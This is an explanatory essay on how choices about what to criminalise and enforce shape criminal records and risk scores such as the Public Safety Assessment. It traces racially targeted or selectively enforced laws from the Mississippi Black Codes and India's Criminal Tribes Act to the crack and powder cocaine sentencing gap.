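# Risk as a Proxy for Race: How Choices About What to Punish Have Been Used Against Minorities

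## How a crime record comes about, and the argument in outline

Judges, parole boards and prison authorities in the United States often consult a risk score before deciding whom to hold and whom to release. The score estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. It draws heavily on the person's criminal history, meaning recorded arrests, charges, convictions and sentences rather than what the person has actually done. "Risk as a proxy for race" is the claim that decisions based on such scores sort people by race, even when race is not an input.

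The phrase "risk as a proxy for race" comes from Bernard Harcourt, a Columbia law professor who also represents death row prisoners in Alabama. *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (Harcourt, 2015) argued against reformers who hoped to shrink the prison population by releasing people with low risk scores. Khalil Gibran Muhammad, a historian at Princeton, traces the idea of Black criminality to the use of crime statistics after slavery in *The Condemnation of Blackness* (2019, first published in 2010).

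Both men's arguments depend on how a criminal record comes into being, and a very small offence shows the process well.

### One can of beer

Drinking a can of beer in a park in Washington, D.C., is an offence only because lawmakers chose to make it one. The D.C. Code's *Drinking of alcoholic beverage in public place prohibited; intoxication prohibited* makes it a misdemeanour, a lesser crime, punishable by a fine, up to 60 days in jail, or both. The same section exempts a front porch or terrace if the drinker lives there or has permission. To drink legally, someone whose flat has neither must therefore stay inside or find a licensed bar.

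A criminalisation choice is a decision by lawmakers or officials about which conduct is a crime, how heavily to punish it, or where to enforce the law. For example, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 74* (2016) cut the maximum jail term for an open container of alcohol from five days to one, and added a civil penalty of up to $25 as an alternative. The council gave its reasons in *Criminal Justice Reform*. In 2015 police had written more than 150,000 criminal summonses (orders to appear in court) for open containers and four other minor offences. Some of those summonses left people with a permanent criminal record, and missing one court date led to an arrest warrant.

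The next step is policing. The justice system does not respond to most crime, because so much of it goes undiscovered or unreported, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics explains in *The Justice System*. A burglary victim may call the police, but drinking a beer in a park seldom has a victim, so the number of recorded drinking offences depends mostly on how many officers walk through the park and what they are looking for. After the federal government began a law enforcement surge in Washington in August 2025, open-container charges rose 500 percent compared with 2024, according to D.C. Witness, a non-profit that follows the city's criminal cases. The drinking law had not changed, so the rise is far more likely to reflect a change in policing than a change in residents' drinking. The surge has its defenders, because police also reported steep falls in homicide and carjacking.

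Enforcement varies just as much from one district to another. New York has 78 police precincts, but officers in one of them, the 40th in the South Bronx, wrote more than 60 percent of the city's criminal summonses for loitering in 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to *South Bronx, East New York lead NYC in littering and panhandling tickets* (Feuerherd and Chen, 2026). A police spokesperson pointed to calls to the city's complaint line, which had risen 215 percent in that precinct since 2015, but did not immediately say whether the precinct had more than its share of calls about low-level offences. Michael Rempel, who worked on the data, said "clearly it's a choice" and told the reporters that officers do not go out for loitering or open containers after such calls.

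A police department can stop enforcing an offence without the legislature. In November 2026, New York's police department told its officers to stop writing tickets for spitting, except in the transit system, according to *NYPD curbs spitting and idling tickets amid complaints about quality-of-life crackdown* (Feuerherd, 2026). Spitting still violated the city's litter ordinance.

The officer then decides whether to warn, ticket or arrest the person holding the can. The police department's patrol guide, as described by the New York news outlet THE CITY (2023), encouraged civil tickets for public drinking but required a criminal summons for anyone who had two or more felony arrests in the previous two years, was on probation or parole, had an open warrant, or had ignored three civil summonses. Two friends drinking together could therefore be treated differently because of their records, with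 one getting a $25 ticket and the other a summons to appear in court. Officers could also issue a criminal summons for "a legitimate law enforcement reason" without specifying what it was, and they used that category for most criminal summonses in 2022 and 2023.

An arrest does not always lead to court. According to a court opinion on FindLaw, Washington police arrested Patrick Kincaid over an open container in 2014. At the station house, they offered to resolve the case if he gave up $25 and his right to a hearing, and he accepted. Under the D.C. Code, this procedure, called "post-and-forfeit", ends the case without a conviction, but by default the person keeps an arrest record.

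A prosecutor decides whether to charge someone who has been arrested, and may still drop the charge later. In recent years, Washington's federal prosecutors had declined to prosecute about half of the arrests police made, according to the ABA Journal's *At DC Superior Court, a system up at all hours*. During the 2025 surge, their chief, Jeanine Pirro, ordered them always to file the stiffest charges possible. At that year's Labor Day session, one person in the courtroom had spent two nights in jail after an arrest for carrying an open bottle of tequila to a bus station. Prosecutors dropped one man's open-container charge when his turn came.

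In court the defendant may plead guilty, go to trial or enter a diversion programme, which ends the case on completion but is often open only to people with a clean record. *Trends in Criminal Summons Issuance, Outcomes, and Racial Disparities, 2023-2024*, from the Data Collaborative for Justice, found that New York courts threw out over 65 percent of criminal summonses from 2024 for paperwork errors or legal insufficiency, and that only 9 percent ended in a conviction. But people have to turn up to have a summons thrown out, and THE CITY reported that more than one in four criminal summonses from 2022 led to an arrest warrant.

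### How the record becomes a number

Suppose police later arrest the same drinker for something else, in a place that uses the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The PSA is a risk instrument, a scoring tool for decisions about bail, sentencing, prison or parole. Judges use it when deciding whether to release someone before trial. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an organisation that supports PSA users, lists nine factors. Two are the person's age and whether the current charge is violent. The other seven concern pending charges, past convictions, missed court dates and past sentences to incarceration.

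Whether the beer counts depends on all the earlier decisions. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff count a misdemeanour conviction only if the offence could have brought incarceration, so a conviction in Washington, where the beer can bring 60 days, counts and a civil ticket in New York does not. Staff must check records from other states. They apply the law as it stood on the date of conviction, so a conviction still counts if a legislature later downgrades the offence to an infraction, unless a court has expunged or overturned the conviction. A missed court date counts even if the court later dismissed the case.

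The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers sets out the points in NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*. For a 30-year-old with a non-violent new charge and no other history, the beer would add this much:

| What the beer left behind | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points for a new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning, a civil ticket or a completed diversion programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
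| A conviction and a fine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years, case dismissed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A charge still open at the time of the new offence | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An open charge adds three times as many points for a new arrest as a conviction does, although many open charges end without a conviction. The grid's wording covers only class A and B misdemeanours, which is narrower than the manual's test, so even the conviction might count in one place and not in another. The points for missing court and for a new arrest are then converted to scales from 1 to 6, and the points for a new violent arrest are converted to a yes-or-no flag. The judge weighs these results with other information.

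Actuarial risk assessment estimates the chance of a future event, usually rearrest, from the rates observed among people with similar recorded traits. The term comes from insurance. An insurer cannot know whether a given driver will crash, so it sets the premium by how often similar drivers have crashed.

The simplest such rate is the base rate, or how common an outcome is in a whole group. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, about half of the people who leave state prisons in the United States go back to prison, so the base rate of return is about 50 percent. An instrument refines a base rate by comparing groups within the whole. In an invented example, police rearrest 200 of 1,000 people awaiting trial at home, a base rate of 20 percent. They rearrest 120 of the 400 people who have an earlier conviction, or 30 percent, and 80 of the 600 who don't, or about 13 percent. An instrument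 built on these numbers will rate the next person with a conviction as the higher risk, although 70 percent of the people with convictions were not rearrested.

Arrest also differs from crime. The PSA counts an arrest by citation or summons as a new arrest, so a citation for a second beer in the park can count as the outcome being predicted, just as the first beer counted as a predictor. More police in the park will increase the number of both predictors and outcomes recorded.

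Such estimates are now used well beyond bail. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) says they inform decisions about where to police, how to manage prisons and, more recently, how to sentence. The First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, relies on risk assessment to allocate prison programmes and determine releases. *Judging Risk*, a *California Law Review* article, counts at least a hundred mentions of risk in the Act.

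### Racial gaps and racial discrimination

THE CITY calculated that New York police issued 33 criminal summonses for every 10,000 Black and Hispanic residents and three for every 10,000 white residents. This is a racial gap, a difference in how often something happens to members of different racial groups. Calling it racial discrimination would add a claim about the cause, that someone treated people worse because of their race.

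The gap alone cannot establish the cause. Officers might ticket Black drinkers and let white drinkers go. Commanders might send more officers into Black neighbourhoods, out of prejudice or because residents there call the police more often. White New Yorkers might do more of their drinking on private terraces. The patrol guide's rule about earlier felony arrests could also produce a gap if one group had more such arrests, even if every officer applied it evenly. The rule would then have a disparate impact, meaning that it burdens one group more than others without mentioning that group. Mayson writes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that risk algorithms tend to have disparate racial impacts, a claim about their results that leaves open what their designers intended.

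Equal summons rates can mislead too. If one group drank in parks half as often as another but police watched it twice as closely, both groups would receive summonses at the same rate.

### The argument in five steps

Harcourt's essay and the work of Muhammad and other historians fit together into one argument, which runs as follows.

1. What counts as crime is a choice, and it has often followed racial hierarchy. Lawmakers and officials decided what to punish, how hard and where, and their decisions often helped to keep some groups beneath others.
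2. People read the resulting figures as facts about a race. Counts of arrests and prisoners, which partly reflected those decisions, passed for a measure of how criminal a group was.
3. Risk scoring came to rest on the criminal record. Harcourt's phrase is that risk "has collapsed into prior criminal history".
4. That record is a proxy for race. It does the work of race in a decision, although the official who decides may never consider race at all.
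5. So deciding by risk widens racial gaps. In an earlier version of the essay, Harcourt (2010) wrote that using risk tools to cut prison populations would "unquestionably aggravate" the racial imbalance in prisons.

The fifth step rests on arithmetic. *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (Marquette University Law School, 2010) summarises Harcourt's concern that early release for low-risk prisoners would disproportionately benefit white ones. In a hypothetical prison with 500 Black and 500 white prisoners, a score rates 20 percent of the Black prisoners and 40 percent of the white prisoners as low-risk. If the prison releases everyone rated low-risk, 400 Black and 300 white prisoners remain, and the Black share rises from 50 to 57 percent. The prison also holds 100 fewer Black people, and a reader who cares more about that number than about the share may accept every step of the argument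 and still favour the releases.

Each step can hold or fail separately. Lawmakers may have aimed some laws at a minority, but not the laws that produced most of today's criminal records. The history of how people misread crime figures could be right and have no bearing on whether a modern instrument predicts rearrest accurately. An instrument might give more weight to age than to convictions, which would weaken the third step but not the first two. The record may be a proxy for race in only some senses of the word. The conclusion also depends on how decisions made with a score compare with those officials would have made without one, which the first four steps do not show. Judges and parole boards read criminal records either way, so a score widens racial gaps only if the decisions made with it are more unequal.

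## Criminal laws that named a group or let officials choose whom to punish

The argument's first step is that lawmakers and officials chose what to punish, often in ways that kept some groups subordinate to others. Lawmakers could name a group and forbid its members to do what everyone else did freely. Or they could forbid so much ordinary behaviour that nearly everyone broke the law, which left police and judges to choose whom to punish. A statute's text is enough to prove that lawmakers named a group, but proving that officials singled one out under a broad law requires counting the people they chose to punish.

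### Laws that named the group

The Black Codes were laws that southern legislatures passed in 1865 and 1866, just after the American Civil War, to control the work and movement of people freed from slavery. Mississippi passed the first and probably the harshest, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Mississippi Black Code*, which reprints four of the statutes. Its laws allowed freed people to sue, marry one another and own personal property, but they could rent land or housing only in towns, which made it very hard to farm independently. Every Black adult and child needed "a lawful home or employment" by the second Monday of January 1866, with written evidence of it. A worker who quit without good cause before the contract ended lost the wages earned so far that year. Anyone could arrest that worker and return him to the employer for a reward of $5 plus ten cents a mile, which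 the employer could deduct from the worker's pay.

The code also created crimes that only Black people could commit, such as keeping a gun without a licence or making "insulting gestures". Marriage between a Black person and a white person was a felony for both, punishable by life in the state penitentiary. For other offences, the legislature re-enacted the criminal laws that had applied to slaves and free Black people before the war, changing only the manner of trial and punishment, as Teaching American History's *Black Codes of Mississippi* shows.

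The vagrancy statute both named a group and let officials choose whom to punish. Its opening section, which mentioned no race, set a fine of up to $100 for "rogues and vagabonds", jugglers, common drunkards, people who misspent their earnings and many others. The next section applied to "all freedmen, free Negroes, and mulattoes" over 18 whom officers found "with no lawful employment or business". They faced a fine of up to $50 and up to ten days in jail. White people who habitually associated with them "on terms of equality" also counted as vagrants, and faced a fine of up to $200 and up to six months in jail.

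Congress responded in April 1866 with a Civil Rights Act that made citizens of every race subject to the same punishments, and the Fourteenth Amendment added a guarantee of equal protection in 1868. Legislatures could still write broad laws that did not mention race. Georgia had already done so in early 1866, with a vagrancy act that applied to anyone who wandered idly, was able to work and had no property to live on.

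In British India, the Governor General of India in Council's *Criminal Tribes Act, 1871* left it to officials to name the tribes it would apply to. A provincial government first reported that it believed a "tribe, gang or class" to be "addicted to the systematic commission of non-bailable offences". If the Governor General in Council agreed, the province published a notice declaring the tribe criminal, and no court could question whether officials had followed the procedure. A magistrate then drew up a register of members. Anyone who failed to appear for registration committed an offence unless he could prove a lawful excuse.

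Provinces could then make rules about where registered people lived, when they needed a pass to leave and when they had to answer a roll-call. Anyone who broke a rule could get six months of hard imprisonment, a fine or a whipping, and up to a year for a second conviction. Police could arrest without a warrant any registered person found outside the limits without a pass. Someone with no history of theft could become a convict by walking to the next district without a pass, which a neighbour from another tribe could do legally. A second part of the Act provided for registers of "eunuchs" whom officials suspected of kidnapping or castrating children, or of sodomy. It made it a crime for those on the registers to appear in public dressed as women.

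The officials behind the Act were responding to a real problem. The *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Council of the Governor General* of India records the debate. James Fitzjames Stephen, the lawyer who presented the bill, described gangs of robbers from the Meena community, who lived in villages behind twelve-foot thorn hedges and travelled long distances to steal. Police in Ajmer had caught 57 men, and an official sentenced them to seven years each. The High Court at Agra recommended their release for lack of evidence, holding that "it was not a crime to be a Meena" and that being one did not prove a crime. Courts in the Punjab had also ruled the existing roll-calls illegal, and the provincial government blamed those rulings for an alarming rise in crime.

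Stephen proposed changing the law rather than blaming the judges who applied it. He admitted that it was difficult "not to confound the innocent with the guilty" but thought the risk worth taking. He had at first wanted to leave out wandering tribes, because basket-makers who could not travel might be unable to earn a living, but the provinces persuaded the committee to include these tribes.

In 1897, officials who wanted stricter rules cited convictions. A speaker in the Council of the Governor General of India reported that courts had convicted 129 of the 186 male Sansiahs, members of another listed tribe, in Aligarh district. Only 13 of those over 15 had no conviction. If the figures are right, the other 44 without convictions were boys of 15 or younger. The 1871 Act set no minimum age for the register, so officials could register a boy before he had committed any crime.

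The colonial government replaced the 1871 Act with a new one in 1911. India repealed the system on 31 August 1952, five years after British rule ended (Gandee, 2018). The former "criminal tribes" became the Denotified Tribes, and states turned to laws about "habitual offenders". *The Bombay Habitual Offenders Act, 1959* (India Code, 1959) lets the state register such offenders, take their fingerprints and footprints, and restrict their movements. On paper this was a large change, because the label depends on a person's own record rather than birth.

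Prison manuals in Andhra Pradesh, Odisha and Rajasthan described members of wandering or "criminal" tribes as dangerous and likely to escape, and barred them from work outside the prison, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Caste Discrimination in Indian Prisons Case*. The journalist Sukanya Shantha challenged such manuals in the Supreme Court of India. The government's lawyer pointed out that the home ministry's 2016 model manual already prohibited caste discrimination. The court held that classifying people by tribe breached the constitutional ban on discrimination by caste or place of birth (Supreme Court of India, 2024). It ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers and told police not to arrest members of Denotified Tribes arbitrarily. Prisons may still treat someone as a habitual offender, but only as state legislation defines the term. Shantha's side had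 wanted that definition clarified because they feared that prisons would misuse it against the same tribes (Supreme Court of India, 2024).

### From a vagrancy fine to forced work

Mississippi's vagrancy law worked through debt. In January 1866, an officer who found a freedman without a job had a reason to arrest him, because a court could fine officers up to $100 for neglecting the law. A justice of the peace or a mayor tried the case, and a convicted freedman owed up to $50 plus the costs of the case. He could appeal within five days, but only if he posted a bond of at least $25.

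If a Black person fined under the vagrancy law had not paid after five days, the sheriff had to hire him out to whoever would pay the debt "for the shortest period of service". An existing employer had first claim and could deduct the payment from the worker's wages. This rule applied only to Black defaulters, so a white vagrant might owe a larger fine, but the sheriff could not hire him out for it. A Black resident who did not pay a special poll tax was also presumed to be a vagrant, and the sheriff could arrest him and hire him out at once.

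Officials could hire out convicts under laws that did not name a race. An Arkansas act of 1877 applied to anyone convicted of a misdemeanour. In one case before the Arkansas Supreme Court, a sheriff had hired out such a person for 24 months to cover a fine and costs of $283.90, or less than $12 a month.

Georgia's version relied on an 1874 law that allowed convicts to hire themselves out to any citizen. White landowners accused Black farm workers of fraud, had them arrested, paid their fines and made them work off the debt. Nobody knows how many people they trapped this way, because the workers never entered the state prison system. Muller (2018), in *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South*, makes this point to distinguish debt labour from convict leasing, two practices that historians often discuss together.

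### Who went into the convict lease

Under convict leasing, a state handed its prisoners to private companies, which housed, fed and guarded them and put them to work. People fined for vagrancy normally went through the sheriff to a local employer instead. Most prisoners leased by the state were serving longer sentences for more serious crimes, and they worked in coal mines, brickyards and railway camps far from home.

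The motives for leasing were mixed. NCJRS (1996), in a summary of a history of the practice, lists cheap labour, bankrupt state treasuries and a perceived rise in crime, and adds that leasing served racial subordination. Georgia's only penitentiary had burned in 1864, and the state had no money to replace it. A Union general serving as military governor signed the state's first lease in 1868.

Before emancipation, Georgia held so few Black prisoners that its 1862 statistics did not count them separately. By 1880, Black Georgians made up more than 90 percent of the state's prisoners and were imprisoned at more than 12 times the white rate. Emancipation explains some of the increase, because it brought more than 460,000 people under the criminal courts at once. Until then, slaveholders had usually punished them privately. But that cannot explain a twelvefold difference in rates fifteen years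 later, when the same courts tried both groups.

Muller gives these counts of Georgia's leased prisoners in 1880:

| Offence | Black prisoners | White prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 450 | 17 |
| Larceny | 206 | 23 |
| Other property crimes | 57 | 8 |
| Homicide | 121 | 31 |

After adjusting for the state's somewhat larger number of white men, the Black imprisonment rate was roughly 17 times the white rate for property crime and between four and five times the white rate for homicide. A sheriff or a neighbour can overlook a theft far more easily than a killing, so a wider gap in property crime would make sense if white officials and accusers were choosing whom to pursue. It would also make sense if poverty drove more freed people to steal.

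Sentences could be very long. James Watkins received 15 years for taking 15 pounds of meat from a smokehouse, one year for each pound. In Chatham County, which includes Savannah, 76 percent of Black people indicted between 1866 and 1879 were sent into the convict lease, compared with 45 percent of white people. Fourteen percent of Black defendants received fines, compared with 49 percent of white defendants. It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from the judges and juries without knowing what each group was accused of.

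Many leased prisoners died. P. D. Sims, a Tennessee physician, told the National Prison Congress in 1886 that prisons without leasing lost an average of 15 prisoners per thousand each year, while prisons with leasing lost 64. The leased systems he counted held about 10,200 people, so the higher rate meant roughly 650 deaths a year. At the lower rate, there would have been about 150. Southern heat, disease and prisoners' poor health on arrival may explain part of the difference, but former prisoners and prison officials also described hunger, filth and whippings.

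To find out where Black men were most likely to enter the convict lease, Muller searched the 1880 census for every convict named in Georgia's prison report for that year and found more than 96 percent of them. The report listed the county that had sent each man to prison, so he could compare each county's convicts with its other residents. He then tested whether a man's chance of imprisonment rose with his county's population density and with the amount of land Black people owned there. The comparison covered about 243,000 Black men and 281,000 white men in 135 counties. He adjusted for age, marriage, the suitability of the soil for cotton, the share of tenant farms, the value of property worth stealing and the Republican vote.

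If the lease had simply replaced slavery, the risk should have been highest in the cotton belt, where slavery had been concentrated. Muller found the opposite. Black men in the most densely populated counties were over 25 percent more likely to be in the lease for a property crime than those in the least dense. Where Black people owned the most land, the figure was over 50 percent, compared with where they owned the least. (Both comparisons set the 90th percentile of counties against the 10th.)

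He attributes this to planters in the cotton belt, who needed Black workers and did not want the state to take them away. Planters paid their workers' fines, settled thefts privately and intervened when others accused their tenants. In towns, and where Black families had their own farms, white residents saw Black residents as competitors and had little to lose by prosecuting them.

Greater opportunity to steal in towns and richer counties does not easily explain the pattern, because white men in those counties were no more likely to be in prison for property crimes. Black men's imprisonment for homicide also did not rise with Black landownership or population density, though this is weaker evidence than the comparison with white men because it rests on only 121 Black prisoners. Muller could not tell whether the men in prison were landowners or only lived near them, and he had no separate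 measure of how much theft took place. Even so, the pattern fits selective prosecution better than it fits a difference in honesty between counties.

### Parole for labour

In parts of the South, white officials also used their discretion to release Black prisoners, partly because employers needed workers. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of an earlier book by Harcourt, cites a study of Alabama in 1940, when nearly twice as many Black as white prisoners won parole. Employers wrote hundreds of letters to parole boards asking for workers. "I am in need of a negro farm hand," one wrote. Black prisoners in Georgia also won parole in high numbers, even during the Depression, when labour was not scarce. Gross attributes this partly to demand for their work and partly to officials treating crimes by Black people against other Black people as less serious.

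The Alabama figure is a count, not a rate, so it does not show that Black prisoners had better odds of parole. If a prison held 300 Black and 100 white prisoners and paroled 20 Black and 10 white prisoners, twice as many Black prisoners would go free, but the parole rate would be about 7 percent for Black prisoners and 10 percent for white prisoners.

The letters are better evidence because they show what employers wanted and how openly they asked for it. They also fit Muller's finding for an earlier period. Planters who kept tenants out of the convict lease in 1880 and farmers who asked for parolees in 1940 both wanted Black workers in the fields, and officials often agreed. Release on those terms was still a form of control, but it counts against the idea that racial hierarchy always meant more imprisonment. Two men who behaved the same way could end up with quite different records, depending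 on whether a white employer needed them that year.

### Laundry permits in San Francisco

Officials can use a law with an ordinary purpose to single out a group. In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the city's board of supervisors. Fire was a real danger in a city built mostly of wood. The ordinance did not mention Chinese people, but it gave the board no standard for deciding who should get consent. About 310 of the city's roughly 320 laundries were in wooden buildings, and Chinese owners ran about 240 of the 320.

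In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court described how the board used this power. Yick Wo had run his laundry in the same building for 22 years, and both the fire wardens and the health officer had approved it. He and about 200 other Chinese owners applied for consent, and the board refused them all. About 80 owners who were not Chinese kept their laundries under similar conditions. The board turned down only one non-Chinese applicant, Mrs Mary Meagles. Yick Wo kept his laundry open without consent. A court fined him $10, and he went to jail when he did not pay.

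The Supreme Court unanimously ordered his release. The justices reasoned that a law that looks fair still denies people equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". Fire safety could have justified refusing all wooden laundries, or only the dangerous ones, but it could not explain why the board approved nearly every white owner and no Chinese owners. Few later cases had such lopsided numbers, and without them a racial purpose was much harder to prove.

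### Vagrancy in Jacksonville

Vagrancy laws remained in force after convict leasing ended. In 1972 it was still a crime in Jacksonville, Florida, to be one of the "rogues and vagabonds", a common night walker, a juggler at unlawful games or a habitual loafer. The penalty was up to 90 days in jail, a $500 fine or both. Much of the city's list matched the opening section of Mississippi's 1865 statute almost word for word, because American lawmakers had copied both from old English laws against the wandering poor.

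Eight people challenged their convictions in *Papachristou v. Jacksonville* (1972). Margaret Papachristou and another white woman were driving to a nightclub with two Black men when police arrested all four for "prowling by auto". The officers said that the car had stopped near a used-car lot that had been broken into several times, and denied that the mix of races had influenced the arrests. Jimmy Lee Smith, who organised for a Black political group, was waiting downtown one weekday morning for a friend to lend him a car so that he could apply for a job when police arrested him as a vagabond.

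The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down for vagueness, by seven votes to none. Justice William Douglas wrote that ordinary people could not tell what it forbade, since strolling and loafing are usually innocent, and that it encouraged arbitrary arrests by giving police almost "unfettered discretion". He granted that vagrancy laws were useful to the police, but called the presumption that vagrancy arrests stop crime before it develops "too extravagant to deserve extended treatment".

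The defendants only had to show that the ordinance let police arrest almost anyone. Unlike Yick Wo, they did not have to prove that they had been singled out by race.

Officials could also enforce a vague law evenly. This would happen if a city banned being in public "without a lawful purpose" and police arrested 1 percent of Black residents and 1 percent of white residents each year. The ordinance would still be invalid under the Jacksonville ruling, because it gives officers too much power. A claim like Yick Wo's would probably fail, because there is no unequal pattern to show. The second result matters more to the argument about criminal records, because the ordinance would give thousands of people a record they should not have without widening the racial gap in the share of residents with records. It would be a bad law, but it would not be good evidence that criminal law follows racial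 hierarchy.

Even so, policing can be unequal even if arrest rates are equal, just as it could be with equal summons rates for drinking in parks. A new police chief could also upset the balance without a vote, by sending patrols to a different neighbourhood. A broad law therefore makes it possible for officials to single out a minority, but enforcement figures are needed to show whether they did.

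Even under a clearly written law, people still choose whom to punish. Burglary is defined much more precisely than vagrancy, but in 1880 a white Georgian still decided whether to accuse someone of it, and a white-dominated jury decided whether to convict.

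## Criminal laws against a group's customs, drugs or form of an offence

Lawmakers can single out a group without naming it or relying on the police to enforce the law selectively. They can ban a practice that mostly one group follows, such as a ceremony or a way of taking a drug. They can also punish one group's version of an offence more heavily than a similar offence that other people commit. Both kinds of law can apply to everyone on paper, and their defenders can usually cite another purpose, such as health or safety.

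### Hair and opium in San Francisco

In April 1876 California made it a misdemeanour to sleep in a room with less than 500 cubic feet of space per person, roughly an eight-foot cube. Many Chinese workers in San Francisco shared crowded lodgings, and some went to jail rather than pay the fine. In June the city's board of supervisors ordered the sheriff to cut the hair of every convicted male prisoner in the county jail to an inch from the scalp. The ordinance did not mention the Chinese, but Chinese men wore their hair in a long braid called a queue and believed that losing it brought disgrace in life and suffering after death.

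Ho Ah Kow was convicted under the lodging law in 1878 and went to jail for five days because he did not pay his $10 fine. Sheriff Matthew Nunan cut off his queue, and Ho Ah Kow sued for $10,000. Nunan said he was following the ordinance. Justice Stephen Field rejected that defence in *Ho Ah Kow v. Nunan* (1879), ruling that the board had no power to add to a punishment set by the state and that the ordinance denied Chinese prisoners the equal protection of the laws.

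The city called the haircut a health measure, but Field pointed out that a health measure would also have covered women and people awaiting trial. The supervisors had said openly that the rule was aimed at the Chinese, who would pay their fines to save their queues, and the sheriff enforced it against nobody else. Field wrote that judges are not "struck with blindness" when they take their seats. He compared the ordinance to a rule that every prisoner must eat pork, which anyone would recognise as aimed at Jews.

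Field's opinion expressed sympathy with people who wanted to stop Chinese immigration, and ten years later he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion upholding a law that restricted it, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Stephen Johnson Field, Ho Ah Kow v. Nunan (1879)*. His finding is therefore hard to dismiss as partisan.

The purpose of the city's opium law is harder to establish. In November 1875 the supervisors made it a misdemeanour to keep or visit a place where people smoked opium. They set a fine of $50 to $500 and allowed jail terms of ten days to six months. The ordinance did not cover opium in patent medicines or injections of morphine, which is made from opium. The journalist Jacob Sullum argues in Reason's *Anti-Chinese Xenophobia Fueled America's First Drug War* that the supervisors singled out smoking because people associated it with the Chinese.

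In 1886, Matthew Deady, a federal judge in Oregon, suspected a similar motive behind a state opium law. "Smoking opium is not our vice," he wrote, so the law might have come more from a wish to "vex and annoy" the Chinese than from concern about the habit. He upheld a Chinese man's conviction anyway, because he thought lawmakers' motives could not make a law invalid.

George Fisher, a law professor, believes these lawmakers mainly wanted to protect white people. He points out in Stanford Law School's *The Drug War at 100* (2014) that San Francisco's board acted after hearing that Chinese-run dens were serving white men and women, some of them "of respectable parentage". Police often ignored dens that had only Chinese customers. The police chief said all his officers could do was stop the Chinese "from opening places where whites might resort to smoke". An 1887 Idaho law applied only to whites,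 punishing "every white person" who kept an opium den or smoked in one.

Fisher's evidence is stronger on enforcement than on motive. A supervisor could want to protect young white people and also despise the Chinese, and the city passed its queue ordinance only seven months after the opium law. But criminal records depend on whom the police arrest. In the first raid under the opium law, officers arrested two Chinese keepers and four customers, named Whitmore, Martinez, Dennison and Anderson, and a court convicted all six the same day. Even if contempt for the Chinese motivated the law, most of the people first convicted under it were not Chinese.

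### The potlatch

A potlatch is a feast at which Indigenous families on the Pacific Northwest coast mark events such as marriages and deaths, and the hosts give away goods. Canada banned it from 1 January 1885. Missionaries had petitioned for the ban because they thought the potlatch was the greatest barrier to converting people, according to the Knowledge Network's *Potlatch Ban Introduced*. Giving away property also offended settlers who believed in accumulating it. The government wanted the ban because it saw Indigenous traditions as a threat to its authority, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

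Under the ban, "every Indian or other person" who took part could go to prison for up to six months, so a white guest could break the law, but only by joining an Indigenous ceremony. A later version, quoted in The Advocate, covered any "Indian festival, dance or other ceremony" that involved giving away money or goods before, during or after the event. It did not cover presents given at settlers' weddings.

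The ban came in a law that also named Indigenous people directly. Canada's *An Act further to amend "The Indian Act, 1880"*, passed in 1884, made it a crime to incite three or more "Indians" to make a disorderly or threatening demand of a government agent. The maximum sentence was two years.

For decades, officials rarely enforced the potlatch ban, but that changed in the district of William Halliday, the government's agent for the Kwakwaka'wakw people. In 1921, a raid on a village where Chief Dan Cranmer held his potlatch led to charges against 45 people. Twenty-two received suspended sentences, and 20 men and women went to prison, for two months for a first offence or three for a second, according to Wikipedia's *Potlatch ban*.

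Parliament dropped the ban in 1951. When Chief Mungo Martin held the first public potlatch two years later, some people stayed away for fear of arrest, according to The Advocate.

The ban's wording and the missionaries' petitions leave little doubt that the government wanted to end an Indigenous custom. The ban did great harm to the people it frightened or sent to prison, but it led to few arrests in its first 36 years, so it can explain only a small part of any gap in criminal records between Indigenous people and other Canadians.

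### Pigs in Mississippi

Historians of the American South often cite Mississippi's "pig law" of 1876 as an example of heavier punishment for the kind of theft that poor Black people committed. It made stealing even a small pig grand larceny, with a sentence of up to five years. Stealing a tool of the same value could not lead to years in prison. According to *Enslavement After Emancipation* (2011), a post on the blog US Slave, the number of convicts in the state penitentiary rose from under 300 to more than 1,000 within two years, and the law made convict leasing profitable.

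The total does not show how many of the new prisoners had stolen livestock or how many were Black. The large increase also does not show that people were stealing more. The prison count rises when a legislature reclassifies a minor theft as a serious one, because thieves who would have gone to a county jail go to the state prison instead.

Mississippi's lawmakers also had an ordinary reason to protect livestock, because a poor family that lost a pig could lose much of its winter meat. To establish that they were targeting Black thieves in particular, a historian would want the lawmakers' own statements or evidence of how white pig thieves were treated. The state's Black Code, passed only eleven years earlier, makes a racial purpose easy to believe, but it is evidence about an earlier legislature.

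### Crack and powder cocaine

Powder cocaine and crack are two forms of the same drug, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *1995 Report to the Congress* (1995) noted. Dealers make crack by heating powder with baking soda and water until it hardens into rocks that people can smoke. The death of a University of Maryland basketball player in 1986 brought crack to national attention, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015). Later that year, Congress set minimum prison terms for selling cocaine. It took 100 times as much powder as crack to reach the same minimum:

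| Minimum sentence | Crack | Powder |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 5 grams | 500 grams |
| Ten years | 50 grams | 5,000 grams |

Suppose that Carl sells 5 grams of crack and Dan sells 400 grams of powder cocaine. A judge must send Carl to prison for at least five years. Dan has sold 80 times as much of the drug, but he faces no minimum sentence and would have to sell another 100 grams to face the same one as Carl. Dan could be released before Carl even if he supplied the powder that Carl made into crack. If both men had sold the same amount, Carl's sentence would generally have been three to almost eight times as long as Dan's, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy*.

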